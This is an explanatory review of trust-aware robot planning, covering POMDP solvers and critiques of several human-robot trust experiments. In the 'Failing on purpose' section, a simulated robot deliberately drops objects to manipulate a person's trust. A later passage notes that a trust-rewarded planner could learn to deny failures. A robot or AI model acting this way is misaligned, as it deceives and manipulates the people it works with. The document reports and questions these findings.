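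V appears on both sides, so a planner solves the equation in rounds. With one decision left, the value is the best immediate reward. The planner uses this to compute the value with two decisions left, then three, and so on. Lauri and colleagues give a stopping rule based on the remaining error, which is at most γε / (1 − γ) if the last round changed no value by more than ε. With the discount γ = 0.99 that Mangalindan and colleagues use, this bound is 99ε, so guaranteeing an error below 0.01 points requires changes below about 0.0001.

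### Three reasons to choose an action

Kaelbling and colleagues distinguish actions in a POMDP by the reward they produce, the information they provide and how they change the state. Only the reward has its own term in the Bellman equation. The other two affect the value through the next belief.

A hard object shows all three. An uninterrupted attempt is worth 1.25 points on average and asking is worth 1, so counting only the immediate reward, the robot should try when the probability of reliance exceeds 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. That probability is 0.94b + 0.43(1 − b), which equals 0.8 when b = 0.37 / 0.51, or about 0.725. At this belief the two actions earn the same now but differ in the other two respects:

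| At b = 0.725 | Robot tries alone | Robot asks for help |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward now | 1 | 1 |
| Corrected belief after the response | 0.22 if the supervisor steps in (20%), 0.85 if they rely (80%) | 0.725 |
| Average chance of high trust on the next trial | 0.734 | 0.761 |

Learning about the supervisor is useful because the robot can then ask for help when trust is probably low and try alone when it is probably high. Learning does not by itself make the supervisor more trusting, since the beliefs 0.22 and 0.85 average out to 0.725. The robot learns nothing from asking, but asking leaves the supervisor slightly more likely to trust it next time. A myopic policy, which counts only the immediate reward, ignores both what the robot learns and how trust changes.

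### From a grid of beliefs to linear pieces

Mangalindan and colleagues divide the possible beliefs, from 0 to 1, into a grid and run value iteration on it. For every grid point and both kinds of object, the planner computes the value of each action from the previous round's values and keeps the larger value. The next belief usually falls between grid points, so the planner has to round it or interpolate.

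This is easy to program and works well for one hidden variable with two values, but the grid grows very quickly as the number of values increases. In steps of 0.01, a variable with four values needs 176,851 grid points, and one with ten needs about 4 trillion. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) describes a more careful grid by Lovejoy, which divides the belief space into triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents. It also describes using only beliefs that come up in simulations of the task.

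An exact solution is also possible because the value function has a simple shape. Suppose the robot has one hard object left. Asking is worth 1 whatever the belief, which is a flat line. Trying is worth 0.5375 + 0.6375b, which is a rising line. The value function follows the higher of the two, so it is flat up to 0.725 and rises after that. With more decisions left, each line belongs to a plan, such as "try now, then ask if the supervisor steps in and try again if they don't". A fixed plan has one value if trust is high and another if it is low, so its expected value is always a straight line in b. In general

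V(b) = max_α Σ_s α(s) · b(s)

where each α-vector lists the value of one plan for every possible state. The maximum of straight lines curves upwards, or more precisely is convex. This is why information cannot hurt the robot within the model. The average value of two beliefs such as 0.22 and 0.85 is at least the value of their average.

The difficulty is that the number of plans grows rapidly with the number of decisions. With two actions and two responses, there are 2 plans for one decision, 8 for two decisions, 128 for three, 32,768 for four and over two billion for five. The planner can delete many of these because some other plan is at least as good at every belief. Even so, Lauri and colleagues recommend exact methods only for problems with up to a few dozen states.

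### Sampling the beliefs that matter

Point-based methods keep only the lines that are best at a chosen set of beliefs. To improve the solution at one belief, the planner finds the best existing line at the resulting belief for each action and possible response. It combines these lines with the immediate reward into a new line for each action, then keeps the best one. The new line often improves the estimate at nearby beliefs too. According to *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics* (2021), the first method of this kind to do well with hundreds of states took about 50 hours on an 870-state problem in which a robot hunts for a moving target.

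A planner's performance depends largely on which beliefs it considers. *SARSOP* (Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee, 2008) concentrates on beliefs the robot could reach from its starting belief by acting optimally. In the object-collection task, suppose the supervisor steps in on the first hard object and the belief falls to 0.30. If the best policy is to ask for help until trust recovers, the belief climbs through 0.39, 0.47, 0.54 and so on over the following hard objects. The planner gains little by examining the beliefs that would follow from trying again at 0.30.

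The optimal policy is unknown at the start, so SARSOP approaches it by repeatedly narrowing the gap between a lower and an upper bound on the value function. The lower bound is made of lines for plans it has already found, and the upper bound can come from the easier problem where the state is visible. Starting from the initial belief, SARSOP repeatedly follows the action with the highest upper bound and the response that contributes most to the gap. It then updates the lines at the beliefs along this path and discards beliefs and lines that a good policy would not need. It stops when the gap at the initial belief is small enough or time runs out, and returns the best policy so far.

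Kurniawati and colleagues explain that this search is worthwhile because finding a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard even when an optimal policy visits only a small region of beliefs, but much easier given a set of beliefs that covers that region. By 2008, point-based planners could solve problems with hundreds of states in seconds, and SARSOP can handle some with up to about 100,000 states in reasonable time. SARSOP remains in use; *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) uses it to compute near-optimal baselines.

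For problems that are too large even for this, the robot can plan during the task, from its current belief only. With two possible actions and two possible responses at each step, a complete search tree has about a million branches after ten steps, so online planners such as POMCP and DESPOT sample possible futures instead. They need only a simulator of the person and the task, but they must compute while the person waits.

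### QMDP

A cheaper method, QMDP, takes its name from the Q-values of a Markov decision process, the version of the problem in which the state is visible. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced it. The planner first computes Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, as if it could always see the state. The robot then chooses the action with the highest average under its belief:

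a = argmax_a Σ_s b(s) · Q(s, a)

QMDP chooses actions as if the robot, though uncertain now, will know the state after its next action. It looks ahead, so it accounts for how an action affects the person's trust. But it never chooses an action in order to gain information, because it assumes the robot will learn the state anyway.

Akash and colleagues used QMDP, an approximate method, to choose how much explanation a robot gives with its armour recommendations. They say value iteration could solve the problem exactly, but they chose an approximation because the exact computation grows exponentially with the number of actions and responses, and real tasks may have many more of both. The robot controls only the amount of explanation, not which recommendation comes next or whether the last one was right, so the planner averages over those two factors.

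QMDP's failure to value information probably matters little in that model. The chance of each response depends only on trust and workload, so the person's response is equally informative at every level of explanation. The response also nearly reveals the person's trust, since people with high trust accept the recommendation 97.9% of the time and those with low trust reject it 99.7% of the time. In the object-collection task, by contrast, trying provides information that asking does not, and QMDP ignores this advantage.

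| Method | Suitable problems | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration on a grid | Two or three hidden values | The grid grows very fast with more values |
| Exact linear pieces | Up to a few dozen states | The number of plans explodes |
| Point-based planning (SARSOP) | From hundreds of states to about 100,000 | Less reliable at beliefs it did not expect |
| Online tree search (POMCP, DESPOT) | Larger problems, or ones with only a simulator | Needs computing time during the task |
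| QMDP | Any size that would be solvable with a visible state | Never acts to learn |

### How much does looking ahead matter on a hard object?

Mangalindan and colleagues found that the robot should never ask for help with an easy object, because trying is worth at least 2.7 points even when trust is low. With a hard object, their long-horizon policy tries alone if the robot's estimated probability that the person's trust is high exceeds about 0.73, and otherwise asks for help. Comparing only immediate rewards gives almost the same threshold, 0.725.

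QMDP makes it possible to see by hand what the future contributes. Let D be the number of extra points that a supervisor with high trust is worth from the next trial on, compared with one with low trust. On a hard object, trying is better than asking by

0.175 − 0.096 · D if trust is high

−0.4625 + 0.156 · D if trust is low

The first number in each line is the difference in immediate reward, 1.175 or 0.5375 minus 1. The second comes from the effect on trust. With a trusting supervisor, trying lowers the chance of high trust on the next trial from 1 to 0.903, because the robot may fail or the supervisor may step in. With a distrustful one, it raises the chance from 0.13 to 0.288. Weighting the two lines by the belief gives the threshold

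b* = (0.4625 − 0.156 · D) / (0.6375 − 0.252 · D)

With D = 0, the threshold is the myopic 0.725. If easy and hard objects are equally common, as in the team's later experiment, high trust earns an average of 0.129 points more per trial. Part of this advantage carries over to the next trial, so D = 0.129 + 0.867 · D, which gives D = 0.97. The threshold then rises to 0.79, so a robot that plans for future trials is slightly more careful with the trust it probably has.

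The information gained from trying lowers the threshold again. Value iteration with the full belief update gives a threshold of about 0.7, and between 0.65 and 0.75 trying and asking differ by only about 0.01 points. Looking ahead therefore hardly affects this policy, because near the threshold the effect on trust favours asking while the information favours trying.

Inferring trust affects the robot's decision much more than the planning horizon does. A robot that ignores trust can only use the average reliance rate on hard objects, 81.5%. At that rate, trying is worth 1.02 points, so the robot would never ask for help, even after several interventions in a row. Errors in the fitted model also matter more than the planning horizon. The model estimates a 0.43 chance that a distrustful supervisor relies on the robot, with a reported error of 0.15. If the chance were 0.28, the myopic threshold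 would be 0.79, and if it were 0.58, the threshold would be 0.61.

Mangalindan and colleagues describe the policy as building trust by asking for help when trust is low, but the two lines above also cast doubt on that interpretation. In their fitted model, trying restores a distrustful supervisor's trust more than twice as often as asking does, because a success on a hard object is so effective. The robot asks because asking earns 1 point and trying earns 0.54. The repair probabilities have large errors, so asking could actually restore trust more often than trying.

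Looking ahead becomes important if distrustful supervisors rely on the robot less often for easy objects. In the fitted model, they still rely on it for 97% of them, so losing their trust makes little difference there. If they relied on it for only 90%, the myopic threshold on hard objects would stay at 0.725, because it does not depend on easy objects, but D would rise to 1.71 and the QMDP threshold to 0.95. Information does little to lower the QMDP threshold this time, since even a robot certain of high trust would gain only about 0.01 points by trying.

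At 80%, the QMDP policy reverses. The robot asks trusting supervisors for help with hard objects, since a failure would reduce their trust, and tries alone with distrustful ones to try to gain theirs. Engineers should be wary of this reversal because it depends on the uncertain repair probabilities, but it shows how much a policy can change when trust affects many later decisions.

### The response missing from the printed update

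Mangalindan and colleagues print a belief update that contains only the prediction step. They may have shortened the formula, but their definition of the belief also mentions only the experience, the object, the robot's action and the previous belief. Even under that definition, the formula should include a correction based on the experience, because a faulty experience is more likely when trust is low. Applying Bayes' rule to the experience alone would lower the belief from 0.82 to 0.49 after a faulty trial on a hard object, while the printed formula gives 0.57.

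The omission affects how long the robot keeps asking for help. Take the published threshold of 0.73 and a run of hard objects that begins at 0.82:

| What happened on the first object | Belief with the response | Requests before trying again | Belief with the printed formula | Requests before trying again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor stepped in | 0.30 | 7 | 0.57 | 4 |
| Supervisor relied, robot failed | 0.62 | 3 | 0.57 | 4 |

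With the printed formula, the robot resumes trying too early with the supervisor who stepped in, when the correct belief is only 0.60. That attempt averages 0.92 points, about 0.08 less than asking. With the supervisor who let it fail, the robot asks once too often and loses about 0.02 points.

The losses are small, partly because asking and trying have similar value on hard objects. If the robot in the team's second experiment used the printed formula, the small losses may help explain why it still outscored a robot that ignored trust. Leaving out the supervisor's response would matter more in a task where a wrong guess about trust does more harm, or where that response is the only evidence. Under the printed formula, the robot always forms the same belief about two supervisors who have the same sequence of objects and experiences, even if one never touches the joystick and the other steps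 in repeatedly.

### Acting to learn about a person

In the object-collection task, the robot learns about trust as a side effect of trying to earn points. In other tasks, the robot can do better by choosing an action mainly for what the person's reaction will reveal. A planner that fully solves the Bellman equation chooses such actions without any added incentive, because information raises the value of later decisions. Approximate planners often need an explicit bonus for gathering information.

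An early example is *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction*, in which a robot car is trying to change lanes next to a human driver who may be aggressive or conservative. The car learns nothing by waiting, because both kinds of driver keep their speed, but a conservative driver slows down if the car starts to move over. The planner keeps the belief fixed while it looks ahead, but it adds a bonus for actions that should change the belief a lot at the next step.

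The researchers ran 200 simulations of each scenario, testing the car against simulated drivers based on recordings of ten people who had each driven in both styles. When the cars started far enough apart or the robot car was slow, it reached its goal faster by exploring than by following a myopic policy, and fewer than 2% of runs had a near miss. When the cars started close together at high speed, the bonus made the robot car dangerous. Its near-miss rate at an intersection exceeded the 0.35 that an earlier traffic study had found in ordinary driving. The researchers therefore multiplied the bonus by an estimate of how safe each action was, learned from a careful human driver, which greatly reduced near misses.

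Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, look for situations in which people with different goals would do different things next. They call these critical decision points. For a situation s, they add up the disagreement between every pair of possible goals:

M(s) = Σ_(i<j) D(π_i(· | s), π_j(· | s))

Here π_i(· | s) gives the probabilities of the person's next action if they have goal i, and D measures how different two such distributions are. If M(s) is large, the robot can learn a lot about the person's goal from their next move.

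In the main example, a person and a robot take turns preparing one of 30 dishes, and the robot does not know which. Salad and stew share many ingredients, so the robot fetches those first. The person then has to put the kale in either the bowl or the pan, which narrows down the dish. The planner looks four moves ahead and considers the five most likely actions at each move. It favours actions that are useful for many dishes and likely to lead to a revealing choice. The printed cost function seems to have a sign error, because the planner minimises it but useful, general actions increase it. The described behaviour is still clear.

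In simulation, a dish took an average of 18.7 steps with no wasted moves. The method added 0.70 steps. A planner that maximised the expected information about the goal added 7.02, and one that updated its belief but did not try to learn added 11.0. The information-maximising planner did badly because it often took very specific actions, such as fetching an onion when the dish was a smoothie. A version of the new method that ignored the earlier actions added 9.46 steps, so most of the benefit depended on taking the history into account.

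The simulated people followed valid recipes and never changed their minds, and the robot knew all 30 dishes in advance. Ghose and colleagues also ran two trials with a real robot arm, with one of the researchers as the partner. The method took one extra step in the first trial and three in the second, while the other planners took seven to ten.

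## Do people and machines work better together when the machine tracks trust?

A policy that is optimal for a fitted model can still work badly with real people, so researchers have to test it on them. Three groups did this with trust as the hidden state, each fitting a model to one set of participants, computing a policy from it, and comparing that policy with a simpler alternative on new participants. In two studies, teams scored more points with the trust-tracking robot. In the third, tracking trust let the designers trade decision quality against speed but did not improve both.

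| | Table clearing | Armour advice | Object collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | Trust, seven levels | Trust and workload, two levels each | Trust, two levels |
| People in the fit | 222 | 196 | 33 |
| People in the test | 201 online, 20 in person | 100 and 97, online | 18 in person |
| What the robot chooses | Order of objects | How much to show | Whether to ask for help |
| Compared with | Riskiest object first | Fixed displays | Never asking |

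How much we can learn about tracking trust from these results depends on the last row. A robot that tracks trust may do better simply because the other robot followed a bad plan.

### Clearing the safest objects first

Chen and colleagues collected their data with online videos of a robot arm that clears three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the arm moves towards an object, the participant can let it continue or step in and pick up the object. The team does best when the robot succeeds, because that saves the person effort, and a broken glass is very expensive:

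| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot always succeeded in one round of data collection and usually failed in the other. *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), the first version of the study, used only the round without failures, which had 76 valid participants.

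After every object, participants rated how well they could predict the robot, how far they could count on it, how much faith they had in it and how much they trusted it overall. The average of the four answers is a trust rating from 1 to 7. The log therefore contains a noisy measurement of trust, and the researchers did not have to discover a hidden state with EM. They modelled the change in trust as

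θ_(t+1) = α_e · θ_t + β_e + noise

where θ is trust and e is what just happened, such as a success with the glass. Each kind of event has its own α, β and amount of noise. The researchers estimated them with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that produces a range of plausible parameter values instead of a single best set. Trust rose when the robot succeeded, fell when it failed and stayed level or dropped slightly when the person stepped in. Failures cost the most when trust was high.

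A second formula connects trust to behaviour. Let c be the person's confidence that the robot will succeed with the object, which rises with trust at a different rate for each object. The person then lets the robot continue with probability

P = S(c · r_success + (1 − c) · r_failure)

where S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) and the two r's are the points in the table above. Some values show why it makes sense to start with the bottles:

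| Person's confidence in the robot | Lets it take a bottle | Lets it take the can | Lets it take the glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

A person who doubts the robot will let it take a bottle but not the glass. If the robot succeeds with the bottles, the person may come to trust it with the glass too.

The last row also shows a flaw in the printed formula, which predicts that even people who are certain the robot will succeed step in on 27% of bottles. This happens because the points at stake are small and the formula has no parameter for how strongly people respond to points. But in the later experiments, participants let the robot take the bottles even when their trust was low. The error probably did little harm here, since a bottle is worth only one point.

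The evidence for including trust in the model of behaviour was weak at this stage. The model with trust had a log-likelihood of −153.37, compared with −156.40 for one in which confidence never changes. The trust model uses two coefficients per object instead of one, which adds three parameters. The Akaike information criterion requires a log-likelihood gain of 3 to justify them, and the gain was only 3.03. The researchers attribute the low likelihoods to large differences between people.

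For the tests, the researchers computed a policy with the planner SARSOP. The robot estimated trust from the model alone, without seeing the questionnaires. It took the bottles first and the glass last. The comparison robot, called myopic, used the model without trust and took the glass first, then the can, then the bottles. Both robots always succeeded.

Online, 101 people worked with the trust-tracking robot and 100 with the myopic one. The trust-tracking robot's teams scored more points (p = 0.006), because people stepped in 54% less often on the can and 31% less often on the glass. With a real robot and ten people per group, nobody stepped in on the can and interventions on the glass fell by 71% (p = 0.004 for the points). These are all relative drops, but with ten people per group and one glass each, the 71% is possible only if 7 people stepped in with the myopic robot and 2 with the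 trust-tracking one.

The effect was much larger in person. The difference in points, estimated from the test statistics, was about 0.4 standard deviations online and 1.5 in the laboratory. People may worry more about a real glass than about one in a video, but with only ten people per group, chance could also have exaggerated the effect.

Average trust did not differ significantly between the two robots. The researchers partly explain this with a primacy effect, in which early successes raise trust more than later ones. People often intervened when the myopic robot reached for the glass, but when they let it continue, its early success raised their trust a lot. The trust-tracking robot therefore did better because people trusted it at the right time, rather than because they trusted it more overall.

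The trust-aware robot may not have needed to track trust to choose its order. If nobody intervenes, clearing the table earns 8 points before discounting, whatever the order. A planner that ignores trust would begin with the glass only because the discount factor of 0.99 makes early points count slightly more. The discounted total is then 7.89 with the glass first and 7.79 with the glass last, so the myopic robot chose the order most likely to alarm people to gain about 0.1 points.

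A designer without a model of trust might well have told the robot to start with the bottles. That fixed rule might have scored just as well, because the trust-tracking robot always succeeded and apparently followed much the same order with everyone. The experiments show that the order matters and that the fitted model can find a good one, but not that the robot gains from estimating how much a particular person trusts it.

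### Failing on purpose

The study's more surprising result comes from simulations in which the robot drops the glass 90% of the time. If the person leaves it alone, the average result is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points, while an intervention earns 0, so the robot benefits from distrust. Given the robot's usual actions, the planner has it reach for the glass first, because trust is lowest at the start and the person is most likely to step in.

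Chen and colleagues then let the robot fail deliberately with any object and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 to 0.3. Under the new policy, the robot first reaches for the can to find out how much the person trusts it. If the person steps in, trust is probably already low, so the robot moves on to the glass without staging any failures. If the person lets it continue, the robot infers that trust is too high and deliberately fails with the bottles before reaching for the glass.

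The lower reward for bottles makes dropping them worthwhile. The robot loses at most 0.9 points by dropping three bottles, so it comes out ahead if this raises the chance that the person will intervene on the glass by at least 0.9 / 7.8, or about 12 percentage points. If bottles were worth a full point each, the chance would have to rise by up to 38 percentage points.

Over 10,000 simulated runs, the policy averaged −1.36 points, against −1.65 for one that maximised trust. The difference is small, about 0.06 standard deviations, but statistically significant because there were so many runs. The simulated people behaved exactly as the fitted model predicts, so the result does not show how real people would react. It also does not isolate the benefit of deliberate failure, which would require comparing the policy with one that also maximises points but cannot fail on purpose.

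Real people might react quite differently. The researchers assume that people do not expect the robot to deceive them and judge it mainly by its ability. The participants who supplied the data on failures had no reason to think the robot was failing on purpose. Someone who found out that it had dropped bottles deliberately might start to doubt its honesty, which the model does not represent, and might no longer behave as the fitted probabilities predict.

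There are also simpler ways to protect the glass. The researchers explain that their arm cannot warn anyone because it cannot speak, but a light that meant "please take this one" would probably work better than dropping three bottles. The robot also has no option to leave the glass for the person or ask for help, because in this task it reaches for every object in turn.

### How much should a decision aid show?

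In the building-search study by Akash and colleagues, the robot surveys each building before a person searches it, but only advises the person on which armour to wear. Each mission has 15 buildings. A search takes 7 seconds in heavy armour and 3 in light armour, but meeting gunmen in light armour adds a 20-second recovery. Half the buildings contain gunmen, and the robot is right 70% of the time. The participants did not know its error rate.

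The robot can support its recommendation with one of three amounts of information, which the researchers call levels of transparency. At the low level, it reports whether it detected gunmen. The medium level adds a bar showing its sensor reading, and the high level also adds seven thermal images from inside. The images help people judge for themselves but take time to study.

The rules imply that following the robot is not always wise. These are the average search times for someone who has only its recommendation:

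| Robot recommends | Follow it | Do the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Light armour | 9 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Heavy armour | 7 seconds | 17 seconds |

Someone who always obeys the robot averages 8 seconds per building, and someone who ignores it and always wears heavy armour averages 7. With perfect knowledge, the average would be 5. The best level of trust therefore depends on the recommendation, so the planner's policy aims to raise trust when the robot recommends heavy armour and to prevent too much trust when it recommends light armour.

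The researchers fitted the model to 588 missions, three from each of 196 people, with one fixed level of transparency per mission. In the fitted model, a new participant has a 0.87 probability of starting with high trust and a 0.69 probability of starting with high workload. When the robot recommends heavy armour, the probability that trust becomes or stays high is above 0.91. The thermal images are usually the display most likely to turn high trust into low trust. The researchers see this as a benefit, because people with the images can catch the robot's mistakes.

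But the model cannot fully represent this benefit. Whether simulated people comply depends only on their trust, and their trust depends on the recommendation, the previous trial and the display, not on whether the current recommendation is right. A simulated person whose trust drops after seeing the images therefore rejects good and bad advice alike, while a real person can reject mainly the bad advice. When the recommendation is light armour, the images can save at most 2 seconds in the model, by getting the person to wear heavy armour instead. Someone who could tell from the images whether gunmen were inside would save 4.8 seconds, averaging 4.2 instead of 9.

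The planner weighs these savings against the time people take to decide:

R = ζ · R_decision + (1 − ζ) · R_response

Both rewards are in seconds, so ζ = 0.50 minimises the total time, which is also the goal in the mission instructions. With this weight, the planner never shows the thermal images and mostly uses the medium display. The researchers also computed policies for ζ = 0.91 and ζ = 0.95, which give a second lost through a bad decision about 10 and 19 times the weight of a second of thinking. These policies show the images when the person probably trusts the robot too much. The planner may need such uneven weights partly because the model underestimates the value of the images.

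One hundred people tested the policies for ζ = 0.50 and 0.95 alongside a fixed high display, and another 97 tested the policy for ζ = 0.91 alongside fixed medium and high displays. Everyone completed three missions in random order. With the adaptive policies, people made better decisions than with the fixed low display but took longer, and they were faster than with the fixed high display but made worse decisions. Higher values of ζ brought the results closer to those of the high display. The policy for 0.91 led to better but slower decisions than the medium display.

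This gives an engineer a useful way to trade speed against decision quality, but it may not require tracking trust. If the robot chose at random between the low and high displays at each building, the averages would probably also fall between those of the two fixed displays. To show that tracking trust helps, we would need to see better decisions under the adaptive policy than under random choice at the same speed. A stronger alternative would be a rule that shows the images whenever the robot recommends light armour. This rule needs no estimate of trust, and it has people look at the images when a mistake could lose them 20 seconds.

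The statistical tests do not settle whether tracking trust improves teamwork. They gave very strong evidence that the displays affected decisions and response times differently. But each test covers all the displays and policies at once, so a large difference between the fixed low and fixed high displays would be enough to produce that result. The data for the fixed low display also come only from the earlier group of 196 people. Adding the two rewards for each mission would have been a natural way to compare the policies, since both are in seconds, but the researchers report them separately.

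The model was also fitted to data in which the display never changed within a mission, while the adaptive policies sometimes changed it from one building to the next. The researchers acknowledge that the model ignores any effect of such changes. People might wonder, for example, why the thermal images have suddenly disappeared.

### Asking for help with hard objects

Mangalindan and colleagues tested their object-collection policy, in which the robot asks for help only if the object is hard and the robot's estimated probability that the person's trust is high is about 0.73 or lower. They recruited 39 people to fit the model and excluded six for reasons such as constantly checking their phones. They recruited 20 new people to test the policy and excluded two.

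Each of the remaining 18 participants supervised two robots, one that tracked trust and one that ignored it, in separate blocks of 20 easy and 20 hard objects. The median score was 84 with the trust-tracking robot and 69 with the other. The trust-tracking robot also collected more objects alone, and supervisors interrupted it less. On a questionnaire about the robot's reliability and behaviour, the average trust score was 44.0 before the test, 44.9 after supervising the robot that ignored trust and 50.7 after supervising the one that tracked it. The difference between the last two scores is modest evidence that tracking raised trust (p = 0.03, uncorrected for three comparisons).

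For the points, the researchers report p = 0.0007 from a test meant for two separate groups, although the same 18 people worked with both robots. This mistake is probably harmless. A paired test compares each person's two scores, which removes stable differences between people, such as a general readiness to grab the joystick. It would give a smaller p if people who score well with one robot also tend to score well with the other, and about 0.002 if the two scores were unrelated.

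The choice of comparison robot matters more. The robot that ignored trust never asked for help, because trying a hard object earned an estimated 1.02 points on average, compared with 1 for asking. That estimate comes from roughly 660 attempts and has a standard error of about 0.02, as large as the difference. With a slightly different sample of supervisors, the best policy that ignored trust would have been to ask for help with every hard object.

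We can estimate that robot's score without running it. Its 20 requests for help are certain to earn 20 points. Easy objects earn about 2.79 points each, since even distrustful supervisors rarely interfere with them. The total is about 76 points, 7 more than the median for the robot that never asked and 8 fewer than the median for the trust-tracking robot. So the trust-tracking robot might well have beaten that robot too, but by about half the reported margin.

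### A larger gap than the model predicts

The fitted model can also predict the scores of the two robots in the experiment. For the trust-tracking robot, the score in the table assumes that the robot sees trust directly and asks for help with a hard object whenever trust is low. The real robot has to guess how much the person trusts it, so the model would predict a slightly lower score for it.

| Robot | Predicted average score | Median in the test |
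|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 75 | 69 |
| Asks for help with every hard object | 76 | – |
| Tracks trust | At most about 77 | 84 |
| Tries everything, and the supervisor never steps in | 81 | – |

According to the model, tracking trust should gain about 2 points. The medians differ by 15, and 84 is higher than the average score of a robot whose supervisor never interrupts it. Some of this is luck, because the robot fails at random. A score over one block of 40 trials has a standard deviation of about 13 points, so the difference between the two blocks, averaged over 18 people, would have a standard error of about 4. Chance could add several points to the gap, but it is unlikely to add the extra 13.

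The number of objects the robots collected alone supports the same conclusion. The model predicts that the trust-tracking robot will collect fewer objects alone, about 27 compared with 31, because it hands over many of the hard ones, but in the experiment it collected more.

Supervisors seem to have reacted to the two robots more strongly than the model predicts. One possible reason is that the model was fitted to data from the first experiment, where the robot asked for help with a third of the hard objects at random. Those participants never saw a robot that attempts every hard object without asking. Supervisors might have found such a robot reckless and interrupted it more often. Asking for help might also restore trust much more often than the fitted probability of 0.13 implies.

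Supervisors may also have some idea of when the robot is about to fail. In the model, they do not, so an intervention on a hard object replaces an average attempt, worth 1.25 points. If a supervisor steps in just before a collision, the team gets 0 points instead of −4. Well-timed interventions could raise the average score above 81 with either robot.

If asking for help works mainly by making the robot look careful, the robot may not need to track trust. The researchers already had a suitable comparison, the robot from their first experiment that asked at random. A stricter comparison would match each new supervisor with an earlier one who had worked with the trust-tracking robot, and ask for help at the same points in the sequence. Both groups would get the same number of requests at the same stages, but only the earlier group's requests would respond to the supervisor's own behaviour.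 A higher score in the earlier group would directly show the value of tracking trust. The same design would work for the thermal images.

### The pilot with a robot that always asked

*On Trust-aware Assistance-seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, by Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, reports an earlier pilot that did compare a trust-tracking robot with one that ignored trust. A success earned 2 points, a failure lost 3 and a request for help earned 1. With these rewards, the best policy that ignored trust was to ask for help with every hard object. Five people worked with both robots, on 17 easy and 17 hard objects each time. The median score was 57 with the trust-tracking robot and 51 with the one that ignored trust.

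A robot that always asks can score at most 51, with 34 points for 17 successes and 17 points for 17 requests. Only the trust-tracking robot could score higher, by taking chances on hard objects, where it succeeded 83% of the time. But if it had tried every object and supervisors had never interrupted, its average would also have been about 51. With only five people, its median of 57 could easily be luck.

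The pilot also shows how much the fitted probabilities depend on the sample. Mangalindan and colleagues fitted that model to nine people:

| Change in trust on a hard object | Pilot, 9 people | Main study, 33 people |
|---|---|---|
| A failure or intervention turns high trust low | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| A success turns low trust high | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| A request for help turns low trust high | 0.44 | 0.13 |

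The robot's success rate on hard objects also differed between the two studies, at 83% and 75%, so some of the change may be real. The policy still stayed almost the same, with a threshold of about 0.75 in the pilot. A policy like this can be fairly robust even if its underlying description of trust is not.

The researchers noticed that some people in the pilot lost trust easily and often intervened even on easy objects. These people scored poorly with both robots. A single model fitted to everyone could not adapt to them, although they would presumably benefit most from a robot that tracks trust.

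A later version of the main study adds experiments in which participants' pay depended on the team's performance. Participants in the original data collection received $15 whatever they did. Supervisors may think harder about when to interrupt if their pay depends on the result.

### Newer trials

*Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024), by two of the same researchers, gives the supervisor a second task, tracking a moving target while watching the robot. The model therefore follows two hidden quantities, trust and engagement, which vary continuously instead of switching between high and low. The robot uses model predictive control, which means it plans a short way ahead, takes the first action and then plans again with new information. Participants were more likely to interrupt the robot on hard objects when their trust and engagement were low.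 The new policy outperformed the baseline for most participants, so tracking hidden states seems to help even when supervisors have something else to do.

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* compares ways a robot can respond to a failure. In its fitted model, a long explanation is the best way to repair low trust, while denying the failure is the best way to keep trust from falling. The researchers planned to turn the model into a policy and test it on people in real time. They would have to decide whether to let the robot use denial, since a planner rewarded for trust could choose to deny any failure that a trusting customer sees.

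*Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron, 2026) reports a pilot with a mobile robot that held spoken conversations without a hidden human operator. One version estimated how the interaction was going, including the person's emotional state, and offered help or changed what it said accordingly. The other spoke only about the task and only when asked. Heron concludes that trust develops through the interaction itself, but is limited by how well the person and the robot can communicate. A robot that plans around trust can both lose people's trust and misjudge it if it misunderstands what they say.

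## Can a robot make people more willing to help it?

A robot that gets stuck may need help from a person who has no obligation to give it. Zahedi and colleagues tried to build a robot that earns this help by estimating how willing a person is to help and choosing actions that should make them more willing. In their experiments, people helped the robot more when it had helped them. A robot using their planner got more help than one that never helped people, but it did not do measurably better than one that always helped.

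### A game in which players get trapped

The experiments used an online game on a grid with four rooms. The person and the robot can each collect only their own tokens, which appear in a room in groups of three. Every room has a red door for the person and a blue door for the robot, and the doors swap colours whenever a player enters. If both doors end up in the other player's colour, the player inside can't leave until the other player comes in.

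The game traps one player about 20 seconds into each 90-second round. The other player can keep collecting or take a detour to free them. When the person is trapped, the robot either sets off to free them after five seconds or ignores them. When the robot is trapped, it either signals by making its room flash or does nothing.

The tutorial did not mention that players could get trapped, and the instructions did not specify whether the game was cooperative or competitive. Participants knew that the other player was a robot. Their pay was fixed, at $3 in the first experiment and $4 in the second, so they had no financial reason to free the robot. But an on-screen counter showed the two players' combined tokens, which may have made the game look like a team effort.

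### What an odds ratio of ten means

The first experiment produced the logs for the fitted model. In it, 540 people played five rounds under four conditions: the robot either always or never helped, and either always or never signalled. Zahedi and colleagues report that the odds of a person helping were 10.42 times as high when the robot helped (95% interval 5.09 to 21.32). The odds were 1.74 times as high when it signalled, but this difference was not statistically significant (0.94 to 3.22).

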